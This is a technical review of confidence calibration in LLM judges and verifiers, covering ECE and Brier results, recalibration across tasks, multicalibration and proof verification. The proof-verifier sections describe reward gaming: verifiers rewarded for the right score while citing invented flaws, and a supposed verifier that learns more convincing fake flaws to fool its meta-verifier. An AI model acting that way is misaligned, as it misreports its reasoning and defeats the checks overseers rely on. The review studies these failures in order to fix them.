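The case for stated confidence goes back to *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), by Katherine Tian, Mitchell and colleagues. They tested chat models trained on human feedback, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, on short factual questions. Stated confidence was usually better calibrated than token probability, often with about half the ECE. This is probably because training on human feedback rewards the answer people prefer, which can push its probability well above the chance that it is correct. Stated confidence is a separate output and need not share that distortion. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also cite evidence that such training distorts a model's internal probabilities.

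Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found the opposite on MMLU-Pro, the hardest of their five tests, which has ten options per question. They asked small open models to answer multiple-choice questions and then state their confidence as a decimal.

| Model | Answers right | ECE, token | ECE, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 16% | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26% | 0.32 | 0.67 |
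| Phi-4 mini | 29% | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 23% | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 0.13 | 0.71 |

The models stated average confidences of roughly 85% to 98%. The request included 0.8 as an example, which may have encouraged high numbers, but the averages were even higher than that. When asked for a percentage instead, every model erred in the same direction as before.

Token probabilities did better here because an unsure model spreads its probability over several letters, which lowers the highest one. The same model still gave a high number when asked to state its confidence. The format also helped, because the top probability can fall as low as 0.1 with ten options, but only to 0.5 when a judge chooses between two responses. On the four easier tests, the two methods usually scored about the same or stated confidence did better.

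The choice between raw and rescaled token probabilities can matter as much as the choice between token and stated confidence. When Karmakar and Chatterjee switched from raw to rescaled probabilities, ECE changed by 0.15 on average. The largest change was for Mistral's model on a sentiment test, from 0.89 to 0.07. Part of the average change came from their scoring, which used one rule to find the model's answer and another to mark it. With a single rule, the average change was 0.11.

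A different weakness of stated confidence is that the reply may contain no usable number. With one wording of the questions, Mistral's model gave a readable confidence less than 5% of the time on three of the five tests. A review tool that dropped replies without one would report calibration for only a small part of its output.

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared two scores computed from token probabilities. The first is the average log-probability of the words in the model's answer. The second comes from showing the model its answer and asking whether it is correct, as in P(True). On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Qwen 7B's AUROC was 0.56 with the first score and 0.89 with the second. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, it rose only from 0.59 to 0.67. For TinyLlama, a much smaller model, AUROC on TruthfulQA fell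 from 0.56 to 0.36, which means its wrong answers usually scored higher than its right ones.

Phalod suggests that a model may detect when its reasoning is shaky but miss a fluent falsehood. This is an interpretation, because the two tests also differ in other ways. If it is right, a critic could flag a flaw that isn't there and then confirm it. Phalod also found cases where asking the model improved the ranking but worsened the Brier score or ECE.

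Both of these studies used models with at most eight billion parameters. Frontier models can state much more accurate confidence estimates. On ConfidenceBench, the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores of the 15 models, at 0.103, where lower is better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, at 0.367. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. The test didn't collect token probabilities, so it can't show whether they would do better than stated confidence.

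The volunteer's confidence was more informative than that near-tie suggests. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 83% of questions correctly, so its skill score was about 0.28. The volunteer answered 71% correctly, so their skill score was about 0.50. Some of this skill may come from recognising the type of question, since a quarter of the questions ask for facts that nobody could know without having been there.

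All these measurements concern a model's confidence in its own answers. They are relevant to critics because a flag is also the critic's own claim, but a flag written in prose lacks the fixed list of alternatives that a multiple-choice question provides for spreading probability over. For judges of other models' work, the evidence so far favours stated confidence. In addition to the result for six of the eight judges on JudgeBench, Radharapu and colleagues found that stated confidence ranked verdicts better than the highest token probability for all seven judges they compared, though the difference was almost zero for one.

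No study here varies model size, number of options and difficulty separately, so the reason for the conflicting results is uncertain. A team with access to both scores could label a sample of its own flags, recalibrate each score on half of the sample and compare their Brier scores on the other half.

### Flags at 95% confidence that were right 71% of the time

Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, studied a task much closer to flagging. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers from documents found by a search, and a verifier then checks whether the documents support each claim in the answer. They tested jev-1.13.0, a commercial verifier that writes no text. It returns "supported" or "not supported" with a probability of support, which is part of its output format and is neither a stated confidence nor a token probability.

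A verdict of "not supported" counts as a flag, and the confidence in that flag is 1 − p, where p is the verifier's probability that the claim is supported. The researchers ran the verifier on 495 claims, 297 of which human annotators had marked as supported and 198 as unsupported. They sorted the claims by p into ten bins of about 50. In one bin the average p was 0.05, but 29% of the claims were supported. The verifier's confidence in those flags therefore averaged 95%, while about 71% of them were right.

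With 50 claims, the true share could plausibly be between 57% and 82%, which still rules out 95%. This bin has the widest gap of the ten, so it probably exaggerates the problem somewhat. Annotators' labeling errors could also account for part of the gap.

The paper's error rates measure how reliable the flags were overall. The second column is for GPT-6 Astra, which judged the same claims.

| | Jev | GPT-6 Astra |
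|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims flagged | 152 of 198 (77%) | 170 of 198 (86%) |
| Supported claims flagged | 54 of 297 (18%) | 79 of 297 (27%) |
| Flags that were right | 74% | 68% |

The flags at 95% confidence were apparently no more reliable than Jev's average flag. Yet the scores look respectable by the usual measures, with an ECE of 0.10, a skill score of about 0.36, and an AUROC of 0.87 for separating supported from unsupported claims. Those figures cover approvals as well as flags, and the scores are less accurate for flags alone.

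The flags would also be less reliable in work with fewer unsupported claims. In this sample, 40% of claims were unsupported. If the share were 10%, and the distributions of scores for supported and unsupported claims stayed the same, only about 29% of the flags at 95% confidence would be right.

This overconfidence limits how useful the score is in a pipeline. Do Rosario and Atef simulated a system that keeps Jev's confident verdicts and sends the rest to GPT-6 Astra. They measured balanced accuracy, which gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight, and averaged it over the eleven datasets in the sample.

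| System | Balanced accuracy | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 73.3% | $0.05 |
| Least confident claims sent to Astra | 74.1% | $2.92 |
| Similar share sent at random | 73.4% | $2.81 |
| Astra alone | 73.8% | $8.93 |

The sample is too small to show that any of these accuracies differ. Using confidence to choose which claims go to the second model was not clearly better than choosing them at random, partly because a wrong verdict at 95% confidence is never sent on. Jev's confidence separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.72, well below the 0.87 for separating the claims themselves.

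The researchers chose the confidence cutoff on some claims and tested it on others. When they used the same claims for both, accuracy was 75.8%, but 1.7 points of that came from reusing the data and wouldn't carry over to a new sample. Both researchers work for a company that sells claim verification and is a customer of both models' vendors. They released their predictions and code.

This comparison has no confidence figure for GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI's interface rejected the request for its token probabilities. Developers who use that model as a judge have to rely on its stated confidence or on repeated runs.

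### A score from database checks

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) bases confidence on external evidence. A program extracts checkable claims from a model's answer, such as a molecular formula or the energy released when a compound forms, and looks them up in reference databases. The "trust score" is the share of checked claims that pass, so an answer with three of four claims passing scores 0.75.

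On answers from Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and two open models, the trust score had an ECE of 0.093, compared with 0.139 for the models' stated confidence. Platt scaling reduced the trust score's ECE to 0.060. The trust score does better because the program consults a database, while the models rely on memory. The errors were concentrated in obscure compounds, where memory is weakest. Without the checks, the models got no formulas wrong for well-known compounds but got 58% wrong for the most recent ones.

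The share of checks passed isn't inherently a probability. If one of four claims fails, the score of 0.75 is too low for the three that passed and far too high for the one that failed. When an answer contains only one checkable claim, the score can only be 0 or 1, so it gives no information beyond the flag.

Agreement between runs gave mixed results on the same material. For formulas of rare compounds, disagreement among eight samples caught 86% of the errors. For formation energies, disagreement flagged 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's answers, but only 28% of the flagged answers were wrong. It flagged 94% of the correct answers too, because the sampled values varied whether or not the submitted answer was right.

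Checks against an authoritative database can produce false flags too. An early version of the checker flagged 116 values for band gaps, the energy an electron needs before a material can conduct. Polat and colleagues found that 107 were correct. The models had given experimental values, while the database held computed ones, which run 1 to 2 electronvolts too low. Once the researchers accepted either kind of value, no band-gap errors remained.

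## A recalibrated judge on a new task

A team that has labelled flags on one project and fitted a correction to them will want to reuse that correction on the next. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested how well this works for judges. For each judge, they fitted a mapping from raw score to probability on one task and applied it to another, without changing the judge or the answers it scored.

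A small Qwen model answered 40 questions in each of eight tasks: school mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge, questions about a passage, two kinds of yes-or-no question, dialogue summaries, Python functions, and questions that invite common misconceptions. In the main study, eight open judges of up to 7 billion parameters each saw the question, a reference answer and the model's answer, and wrote a number from 0 to 1 for how correct the answer was. Testing each judge on 56 ordered pairs of tasks gave 448 transfers. For each transfer, Afrin and Shihab fitted a mapping on 24 labelled answers from the old task and tested it on 24 from the new one. They fitted mappings for the new task itself on its other 16 answers.

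For six tasks, fixed rules determined whether an answer was right, for example by matching the final number or running unit tests. For summaries and misconceptions, the rule measured word overlap with a reference, and a small model decided borderline cases, including 65% of the summaries. The prompt included only the first 300 characters of each answer, so a judge might not have seen the end of a calculation or program. This could explain some of the differences between tasks.

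The raw scores had an average Brier score of 0.414. The table shows how much each mapping changed the Brier score (negative is better) and how often the mapping made it worse.

| Mapping | Fitted on | Change in Brier | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt | 24 answers from one other task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature | 24 answers from one other task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature | 168 answers from seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
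| Platt | 16 answers from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature | 16 answers from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

The best mapping reduced the average Brier score only to 0.243. Giving every answer a confidence of 50% would have scored 0.25, so the mappings mostly helped by making overconfident judges less extreme.

Temperature scaling probably transferred better than Platt scaling because it has no intercept b, so it can't carry over the old task's base rate. In 20% of the Platt fits, the slope was almost zero, and the mapping assigned nearly every answer on the new task a confidence close to the old task's base rate.

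Platt scaling fitted on another task did more harm to better judges. Four newer judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters had a raw Brier score of 0.299, and this scaling worsened it in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it worsened the average score from 0.232 to 0.284. Fitting the scaling on 16 answers from the new task instead improved Claude's average to 0.180 and did not worsen its score on any of the eight tasks.

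A mapping can also improve the Brier score while leading to worse decisions. Afrin and Shihab simulated a system that accepts answers scored at 0.5 or above. Platt scaling fitted on the other seven tasks pushed many scores below that cutoff, so the share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37% and the average loss rose from 0.51 to 0.73.

Labels from the new task can also be used to choose a confidence cutoff. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, left the scores of the commercial verifier Jev unchanged and sent its less confident verdicts to GPT-6 Astra. On two new sets of comparisons, Jev alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6. With cutoffs chosen on 100 labelled pairs from each set, the combined system matched GPT-6's accuracy on 570 other pairs, but it had to send 74% of them to GPT-6.

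### What an accuracy gap can show

Afrin and Shihab call the difference between how often answers are right on the two tasks the accuracy gap. They prove that a small gap doesn't guarantee that the mapping will transfer, so a team can't use it in place of such tests.

In the proof, a judge scores half the answers 0.25 and the other half 0.75. On the old task, 25% of the first group and 75% of the second are right, so the scores are calibrated. These percentages stay the same on the first new task, but on the second, 75% of the low-scored answers and 25% of the high-scored ones are right. On each of the three tasks, half the answers are right, so the accuracy gap between the old task and each new one is zero, but the calibration error is zero on the first new task and 0.5 on the second.

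A large accuracy gap can also be harmless. If the judge gave 90% of answers on a new task a score of 0.75, and answers at each score were right as often as before, 70% of all the answers would be right. The accuracy gap would be 20 points, but the scores would still be perfectly calibrated.

A difference between the average score and the share of right answers on the new task reveals a calibration error. If a mapping's scores average 0.7 and only half the answers are right, the average calibration error is at least 0.2. Afrin and Shihab built a statistical test on this bound, but with 1,024 labelled answers from each task it detected only 13% of bad transfers. In the main study, the correlation between the accuracy gap and the change in Brier score under Platt scaling was 0.25, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.55. The correlation fell to 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers.

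A judge's confidence scores can become unreliable on a new task because real flaws are rarer or more common, because the judge is worse at telling real flaws from false ones, or because the same score corresponds to a different chance that the flaw is real in particular kinds of case. Each problem needs a different remedy.

### When flaws become rarer or more common

If only the base rate changes, a simple correction works. Convert the score p to odds, then multiply by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old ones:

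$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}.$$

Suppose a critic's scores were calibrated on a project where 40% of its flags were real, and on a new project only 15% are. The prior odds were 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, on the old project and are 0.15/0.85, or 0.18, on the new one. The ratio of new to old odds is 0.265, and multiplying a score's odds by this ratio corrects the score. A score of 0.8 has odds of 4, which become 1.06, so the corrected score is 0.51. The same correction turns a score of 0.4, the old base rate, into 0.15, the new base rate.

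The correction assumes that the distribution of scores for real flaws is the same on both projects, as is the distribution for false flags. It would be wrong if, for example, the new project's real flaws were subtler and tended to get lower scores.

It also needs the new base rate. A team can label a random sample of flags, or estimate the rate from a verifier's verdicts and the verifier's known error rates, the approach that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) takes to measuring how many responses are right. If the verifier accepts a share h of real flags and a share f of false ones, and accepts a share r of the new flags, then

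$$\pi_{\text{new}} = \frac{r-f}{h-f}.$$

With h = 0.85, f = 0.20 and r = 0.30, about 15% of the new flags are real. This estimate is valid only if the verifier's error rates are the same on the new project.

Afrin and Shihab also tried to estimate the base rate without any labels from the new task. Their procedure starts with a guessed rate, corrects the scores, uses the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeats. In simulations where only the base rate changed, this reduced the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214, while correcting with the true rate reduced it to 0.173. Between real tasks, however, the corrected scores were worse than the raw ones in 49% of transfers. This may be partly because the procedure used only 16 scores, but it also suggests that tasks differ in more than their base rates.

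### When the judge gets worse at telling them apart

Suppose half the flags are real on both familiar and unfamiliar code. A judge gives a high score to 80% of real flaws and 20% of false ones on familiar code, but to 60% of real flaws and 40% of false ones on unfamiliar code.

| | Familiar code | Unfamiliar code |
|---|---|---|
| High-scored flags that are real | 80% | 60% |
| Low-scored flags that are real | 20% | 40% |
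| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Best possible Brier score | 0.16 | 0.24 |

Recalibration can change the scores on unfamiliar code to 0.6 and 0.4, which would be accurate but barely better than giving every flag 0.5. It can't improve the ranking, because a mapping that never decreases can only keep the flags in the same order or add ties. To rank the flags better, the judge needs better evidence, such as the result of running the code.

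*CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a real judge in this position, an open 8-billion-parameter model that chose the better of two responses at most 59% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. Recalibration brought its confidence in line with its accuracy, but no cutoff rule fixed in advance reduced the error rate among accepted verdicts to 10% while still accepting a useful share of verdicts. A system designed to send doubtful verdicts to a stronger judge sent it nearly all verdicts.

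### When the same score changes its meaning

A critic can be calibrated overall but miscalibrated within groups if the groups' errors cancel. Suppose that flags scored 0.8 are real 95% of the time in simple files and 65% of the time in complex ones. Then 80% of these flags are real on a project with equal numbers from each group, but only 68% are real on a project where 90% come from complex files. No single mapping of the score works for both projects, but a critic that reported 0.95 for the simple files and 0.65 for the complex ones would stay calibrated.

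The probe that Gros and Devanbu trained on code may have had a similar problem with prose, where it ranked answers nearly as well but gave probabilities that were too high.

Nobody can detect this kind of change without labels or further assumptions. Afrin and Shihab describe two new tasks with identical texts and scores, where 25% of answers are right on one and 75% on the other. Any correction must give the same number for both, so it will be off by at least 25 points on one of them.

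Researchers can assume that similar texts have similar chances of being right, and give more weight to old examples that resemble the new task. Afrin and Shihab's version worked in a simulation designed so that weighting was necessary, but it made no difference for transfer from one real task to another. A classifier could typically tell the two tasks' questions apart perfectly, so there were no similar examples to weight.

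### Calibration within groups

Multicalibration requires scores to be calibrated within many groups at once as well as overall. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* applies it to judges that compare two responses. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) defines Y as 1 if a person prefers the first response, and f as the judge's confidence in that response. For every group g and every band I of confidence, the average error should be close to zero:

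$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y - f \mid g,\ f \in I\,] \approx 0.$$

The researchers name three kinds of group, based on which response the judge sees first, which is longer, and whether either comes from the judge's own model family. Their method, CaLLM, can also look for unnamed groups. It uses a language model to convert each response into a list of numbers, subtracts one list from the other, and reduces the difference to between 4 and 32 numbers. A search procedure then uses these numbers and the raw score to look for patterns that predict the judge's errors, and corrects those errors.

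The researchers measure each group's error with the Kuiper statistic, which is the range of a running total of errors. Unlike Radharapu and colleagues, they don't give extra weight to high confidence. The multicalibration error is the largest group error, after an adjustment for group size.

The main judge was Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open model from Meta, and its stated confidence was the raw score. Without access to the named groups, CaLLM reduced the median error by 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. The best reductions from methods designed for particular biases were 36%, 22% and 31%. Giving CaLLM the groups reduced the errors further, especially for length. Accuracy also rose by an average of 4.6 points.

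Unlike Platt scaling, CaLLM also uses the text, so it can assign different confidence levels to comparisons with the same raw score and reverse some verdicts. Part of the gain may come from learning which responses people prefer, rather than from correcting the judge's confidence.

This takes many labels. The five datasets have between 709 and 73,900 labelled comparisons, and each test used four fifths of a dataset's comparisons for fitting and tuning. On the largest dataset, the length error was 5.6%, compared with 19.2% for the next-best method. On the smallest, the position error was still 13.4%, and supplying the groups reduced it only to 12.5%.

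CaLLM can't guarantee calibration for a group whose errors can't be detected from the numbers it receives. Suppose a judge is 50% confident in every comparison, and the first response wins 70% of the time in one half of the comparisons and 30% in the other. The judge is calibrated overall but off by 20 points in each half, and CaLLM can't detect this if the numbers it receives look the same in both halves. The guarantee is also weaker for rare groups, even named ones, because a small error across the whole dataset can be a large one within a small group.

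The researchers divided the comparisons into 1,000 unnamed groups, and CaLLM reduced the median error by 52%. But they formed these groups from the same kind of text representation that CaLLM uses, which makes the test easier than one on arbitrary groups. They also fitted and tested CaLLM within each dataset, so the results don't show whether its corrections hold on a new task.

### The same judge on easy and hard items

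Li and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on difficulty. They tested judges on RM-Bench, where each pair has a right and a wrong answer. In the hard pairs, the wrong answer is written more elaborately than the right one. The table gives half of each Brier score they reported, because they counted the error on both options.

| Judge | Mean confidence, easy | Mean confidence, hard | Brier, easy | Brier, hard |
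|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.6% | 94.7% | 0.071 | 0.075 |
| Jev | 88.2% | 84.7% | 0.075 | 0.165 |
| Laya, a small open model | 67.7% | 67.9% | 0.233 | 0.388 |

Jev's and Laya's errors grew because their confidence stayed nearly flat while more of their verdicts were wrong. GPT-6's confidence was just as flat, but its Brier score hardly changed because the elaborate wrong answers barely affected its performance. Jev's confidence also became less useful for telling its right verdicts from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.76 on the hard pairs, compared with 0.84 on pairs written in matching styles. Li and colleagues therefore found two problems, and recalibration could fix the confidence level but not the weaker separation between right and wrong verdicts.

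A model's confidence sometimes rises with its chance of being right. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models to guess a person's age at death and state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables gave the true chance. For the 1-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Confidence rose only about half as much as the true chance.

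Models varied widely in how much their confidence changed with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3's hardly changed, whereas DeepSeek-R1's followed difficulty closely. These models are old and were rating their own guesses, but the test has the advantage of defining difficulty independently of the models' mistakes. If researchers call items hard because judges get them wrong, judges will automatically look overconfident on those items.

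Other studies of judges cover only part of the question. Ferrer et al. (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, had GPT-OSS-120B grade three sets of answers. Accuracy was between 74% and 79%, and calibration error was highest where accuracy was lowest. Fewer than 1% of its stated confidences were below 0.6, which leaves little room for confidence to fall with accuracy on much harder work. Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *AgentJudgeBench*, found that six judges agreed less with a rule-based score when requests to AI agents were more ambiguous. On hard requests without a reference answer, agreement fell to between 77% and 82% for all six, whatever their size. The study reports no confidence scores.

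In *Variation in Verification* (2025), verifiers rejected more correct answers on harder problems but did not consistently catch more or fewer wrong ones. In 39% of the false rejections in the hard set, the verifier worked out its own reference answer and got it wrong. A critic that made the same mistake would raise more false flags on hard work, so a smaller share of its flags at a given confidence would be real flaws.

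Labelling some hard cases can help. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) combined the votes of many judges and found that a mapping fitted on hard items worked well on easy ones, while a mapping fitted on easy items worked only partly on hard ones. The study's figures need caution, because recalibration raised accuracy on JudgeBench from 74% to 99.9%. A mapping that mostly preserves the order of scores can change verdicts only by moving the cutoff, so the jump may mean that nearly all the correct answers had the same label.

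People may also choose the wrong cases to label. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) compares human and model ratings of summaries and finds that the summaries people struggle to rate consistently are often not the ones models struggle with. Features of the summary and its source partly predict which cases are easy for people but hard for models, so a team could use these features to choose what to label.

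## Proof verifiers that reach the right verdict by citing the wrong flaw

A verifier can correctly judge that a proof is wrong but cite a flaw that isn't there. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) describes a training method that rewarded verifiers for doing this, and a way to stop it.

Their verifier is a language model that reads a competition problem and a proof, lists any issues it finds, and gives a score. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions gets 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error gets 0. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs on the same scale. At first, the researchers trained the verifier only to match those scores. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the reward is

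$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times (1 - |s' - s|),$$

where the format term is 1 if the reply contains an evaluation and a score in the required form, and 0 otherwise.

This reward doesn't depend on which issues the verifier lists. Suppose a proof divides by x − y without ruling out x = y, and the expert gives it 0. A verifier that also gives it 0 but cites a missing base case in an induction earns the full reward, even if the proof contains no induction.

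### A second model that checks the flaws

Shao and colleagues' remedy starts with more expert labels. Mathematicians rated the first verifier's written analyses by whether the flaws they cited were real. An analysis gets 0 if all its cited flaws are invalid and 0.5 if only some are. It gets 1 if all the flaws are valid, its wording is accurate and the score it gives the proof fits the flaws. An analysis that cites no flaws counts as reasonable even if the proof is plainly wrong.

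The researchers then trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict these ratings. It reads the problem, the proof and the verifier's analysis, but not the expert's score for the proof. Its training used the same kind of reward, based on how close its rating came to the mathematicians' rating. Finally, they trained the verifier again with the meta-verifier's rating as an extra factor:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \times (1 - |s' - s|) \times R_{\text{meta}}.$$

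The table works through a proof that experts scored 0.5, assuming that the meta-verifier rates each analysis correctly.

| The verifier's analysis | Its score | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the real flaw | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Cites the real flaw and an invented one | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cites only invented flaws | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Cites no flaws | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The score term is multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating, so a correct score can't make up for a wholly invented analysis. The rating penalises invented flaws, and the score term penalises missed ones.

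After this training, the average rating of the verifier's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but its scores were as accurate as before, so measuring score accuracy alone would not have shown the improvement.

The size of the improvement is less certain, because the meta-verifier supplied the ratings and the new verifier had been trained to earn high ratings from it. The average also doesn't measure the share of cited flaws that are real. For example, if half the analyses cited no flaws and all of those were rated 1, the average for the other half would have risen from 0.70 to 0.92.

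Another approach is to reward the verifier for locating the error. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had a model write each step of a proof in ordinary prose and in the language of Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. The first step that Lean rejects and every later step count as incorrect, unless a second model decides that only the formal code was at fault. A verifier trained on the prose alone gets 70% of its reward for labelling steps correctly and 30% for the overall verdict. If steps 5 and 6 are wrong and it flags only step 6, it earns 0.65. This reduces the reward for a correct verdict when the verifier flags the wrong steps, but it could still flag the right step for the wrong reason.

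### Verdicts and reasons on VerifierBench

To measure how often verifiers give the wrong reason, researchers need a record of the real flaws. *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides one in VerifierBench, a set of 888 model-written proofs in university mathematics. Experts marked the first fatal error in each proof and any smaller, fixable errors before it, and explained what was wrong.

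One of the proofs is meant to show that a circle has the shortest perimeter of all smooth closed curves enclosing a given area. It shows that a shortest curve must be a circle, but not that a shortest curve exists. The experts marked this gap, in step 9, as the fatal error and also noted a fixable sign error in step 5. A verifier that rejected the proof only for the sign error would reach the right verdict but miss the fatal one.

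Kong and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B compare each verifier's answer with the experts' notes. An answer gets full credit if it finds all the relevant errors without significant false claims. It gets 0.75 if it finds the main error but misses smaller ones or adds a few false claims, 0.5 if it rejects the proof for weak or wrong reasons, and 0 if its verdict is wrong. The last column of the table shows the credit divided by the share of invalid proofs rejected.

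| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Credit on invalid proofs, with reasons | Credit per correct rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% | 0.80 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% | 0.92 |

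GPT-5.5's 55.1% is an average score that includes half credit for rejecting an invalid proof for the wrong reason, so the share of invalid proofs it rejected for the right reason could be anywhere from 37% to 73%. The share would be 37% if half of its correct rejections earned full credit and the other half rested on weak or wrong reasons. It would be 73% if GPT-5.5 found the main error in nearly all of its correct rejections but earned only 0.75 for each.

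For Claude Opus 4.8, the same calculation gives 32% to 38%. GPT-5.5 may therefore have found the main flaw in anywhere from barely more proofs than Claude to about twice as many. Claude's range is approximate because its acceptance rate on valid proofs differs slightly between the two kinds of scoring, even though a correct acceptance should get full credit in both.

Kong and colleagues examined 95 cases in which GPT-5.5 rejected a valid proof. In 94 of them it had been too strict, for example by objecting to a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation. Many of these objections probably describe something that really is in the proof but that experts don't count as an error. As with the audits of code repositories, the share of flagged flaws that are real depends on who decides what counts as a flaw.

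Other studies also found that verifiers correctly rejected proofs but gave poor reasons. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) used 140 flawed proofs from datasets that didn't record the errors, so they had GPT-5 Mini describe the errors and checked 15 of the descriptions themselves. They then ran two small open models with 12 prompts designed to find errors. One model detected errors in 137 of the proofs and the other in 90, and about 85% of those detections matched GPT-5 Mini's description. The rest may include real errors that GPT-5 Mini missed. These prompts also made verifiers reject up to 37% of correct proofs.

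Weaker judges can do much worse. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested judges on tasks other than proofs, and reviewers called 30% to 75% of one weak judge's correct rejections "lucky", meaning the judge hadn't done the work to justify them.

### What a rejection is worth

If 100 of 1,000 proofs are invalid, GPT-5.5 would reject 73 of them, along with 190 valid proofs, so 28% of its rejections would be right. Claude Opus 4.8 would reject 38 invalid proofs and 32 valid ones, so 54% of its rejections would be right. The table also gives the share of rejections that are right and cite the main flaw, calculated from the ranges above.

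| | GPT-5.5, xhigh | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of proofs invalid: rejection is right | 78% | 91% |
| Half of proofs invalid: right, and cites the main flaw | 39–78% | 77–91% |
| A tenth of proofs invalid: rejection is right | 28% | 54% |
| A tenth of proofs invalid: right, and cites the main flaw | 14–28% | 46–54% |

Claude's rejections are more reliable because it rarely rejects a valid proof, but it accepts 62% of the invalid ones. A mathematician who wants to find as many errors as possible might prefer GPT-5.5, if they have time to check its false alarms.

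### From a wrong proof to a real flaw

A calibrated probability that a proof is wrong is usually too high as a probability that the cited flaw is real. If a valid proof has no real flaws, then for a verifier that cites one flaw per proof,

$$P(\text{flaw is real}) = P(\text{proof is wrong}) \times P(\text{flaw is real} \mid \text{proof is wrong}).$$

Suppose a verifier gives each proof in a group an 80% chance of being wrong, and 80% of them are. Its verdicts are perfectly calibrated. But if it cites one flaw per proof, and that flaw is real in three quarters of the wrong proofs, only 60% of the cited flaws are real. If it instead lists five flaws per proof, and one of the five is real in each wrong proof, only 16% are real.

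A fixed discount wouldn't correct this, because the second factor varies between verifiers and, as DeepSeek's results suggest, can change while the first stays the same. Training a verifier's probabilities with the Brier score wouldn't help if the label recorded only whether the proof was wrong, because the verifier would get the same score whichever flaw it cited. Calibrating its confidence in a flag requires labels that record whether the flagged flaw is real.

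### Using the second model's rating as a probability

The meta-verifier's rating is much closer to what a user wants to know, but it isn't a probability either. It applies to a whole analysis, and a 0.5 can mean that one of two cited flaws is invented, or that both are real but the wording is wrong. A developer could instead have the model check each flag separately several times, and use the share of checks that confirm the flag as the confidence estimate.

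Shao and colleagues already use repeated checks to label new proofs. The verifier analyses each proof several times. When an analysis reports a flaw, the meta-verifier checks that analysis several times and counts it as valid if most of the checks confirm it. The proof gets the lowest score that any analysis gave it, provided enough of the analyses with that score are valid. If no analysis finds a valid flaw, the proof gets a score of 1. Unclear cases are discarded or go to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process entirely replaced human labelling, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with experts' labels.

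The process uses only the majority result, but the share of confirming checks could serve as a confidence score after recalibration on expert labels.

Such a score could also become less reliable as the verifier is trained. Suppose 60% of a verifier's flags are real, and the meta-verifier confirms 90% of the real ones and 20% of the invented ones. It would confirm 62% of all flags, and 87% of the confirmed flags would be real. Now suppose training teaches the verifier to invent more convincing flaws, and the meta-verifier now confirms 40% of them. The share of flags confirmed would rise to 70%, which looks like progress, but the share of confirmed flags that are real would fall to 77%.

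Repeated checks can make the same errors. If each check has an independent 20% chance of confirming an invented flaw, a majority of five checks will confirm it about 6% of the time. But if the model confirms the same fifth of invented flaws every time, the majority will be wrong 20% of the time. This risk is especially high for DeepSeek's verifier because the researchers trained one model to do both the verification and the checking.

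A verifier that cites the wrong flaw can hide the real one. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) used a single model to write proofs, report bugs and, optionally, delete reported bugs that weren't real. They accepted a proof only if it passed five checks. They give no accuracy figures for the verifier, but note that the critical errors it reported almost always needed some revision.

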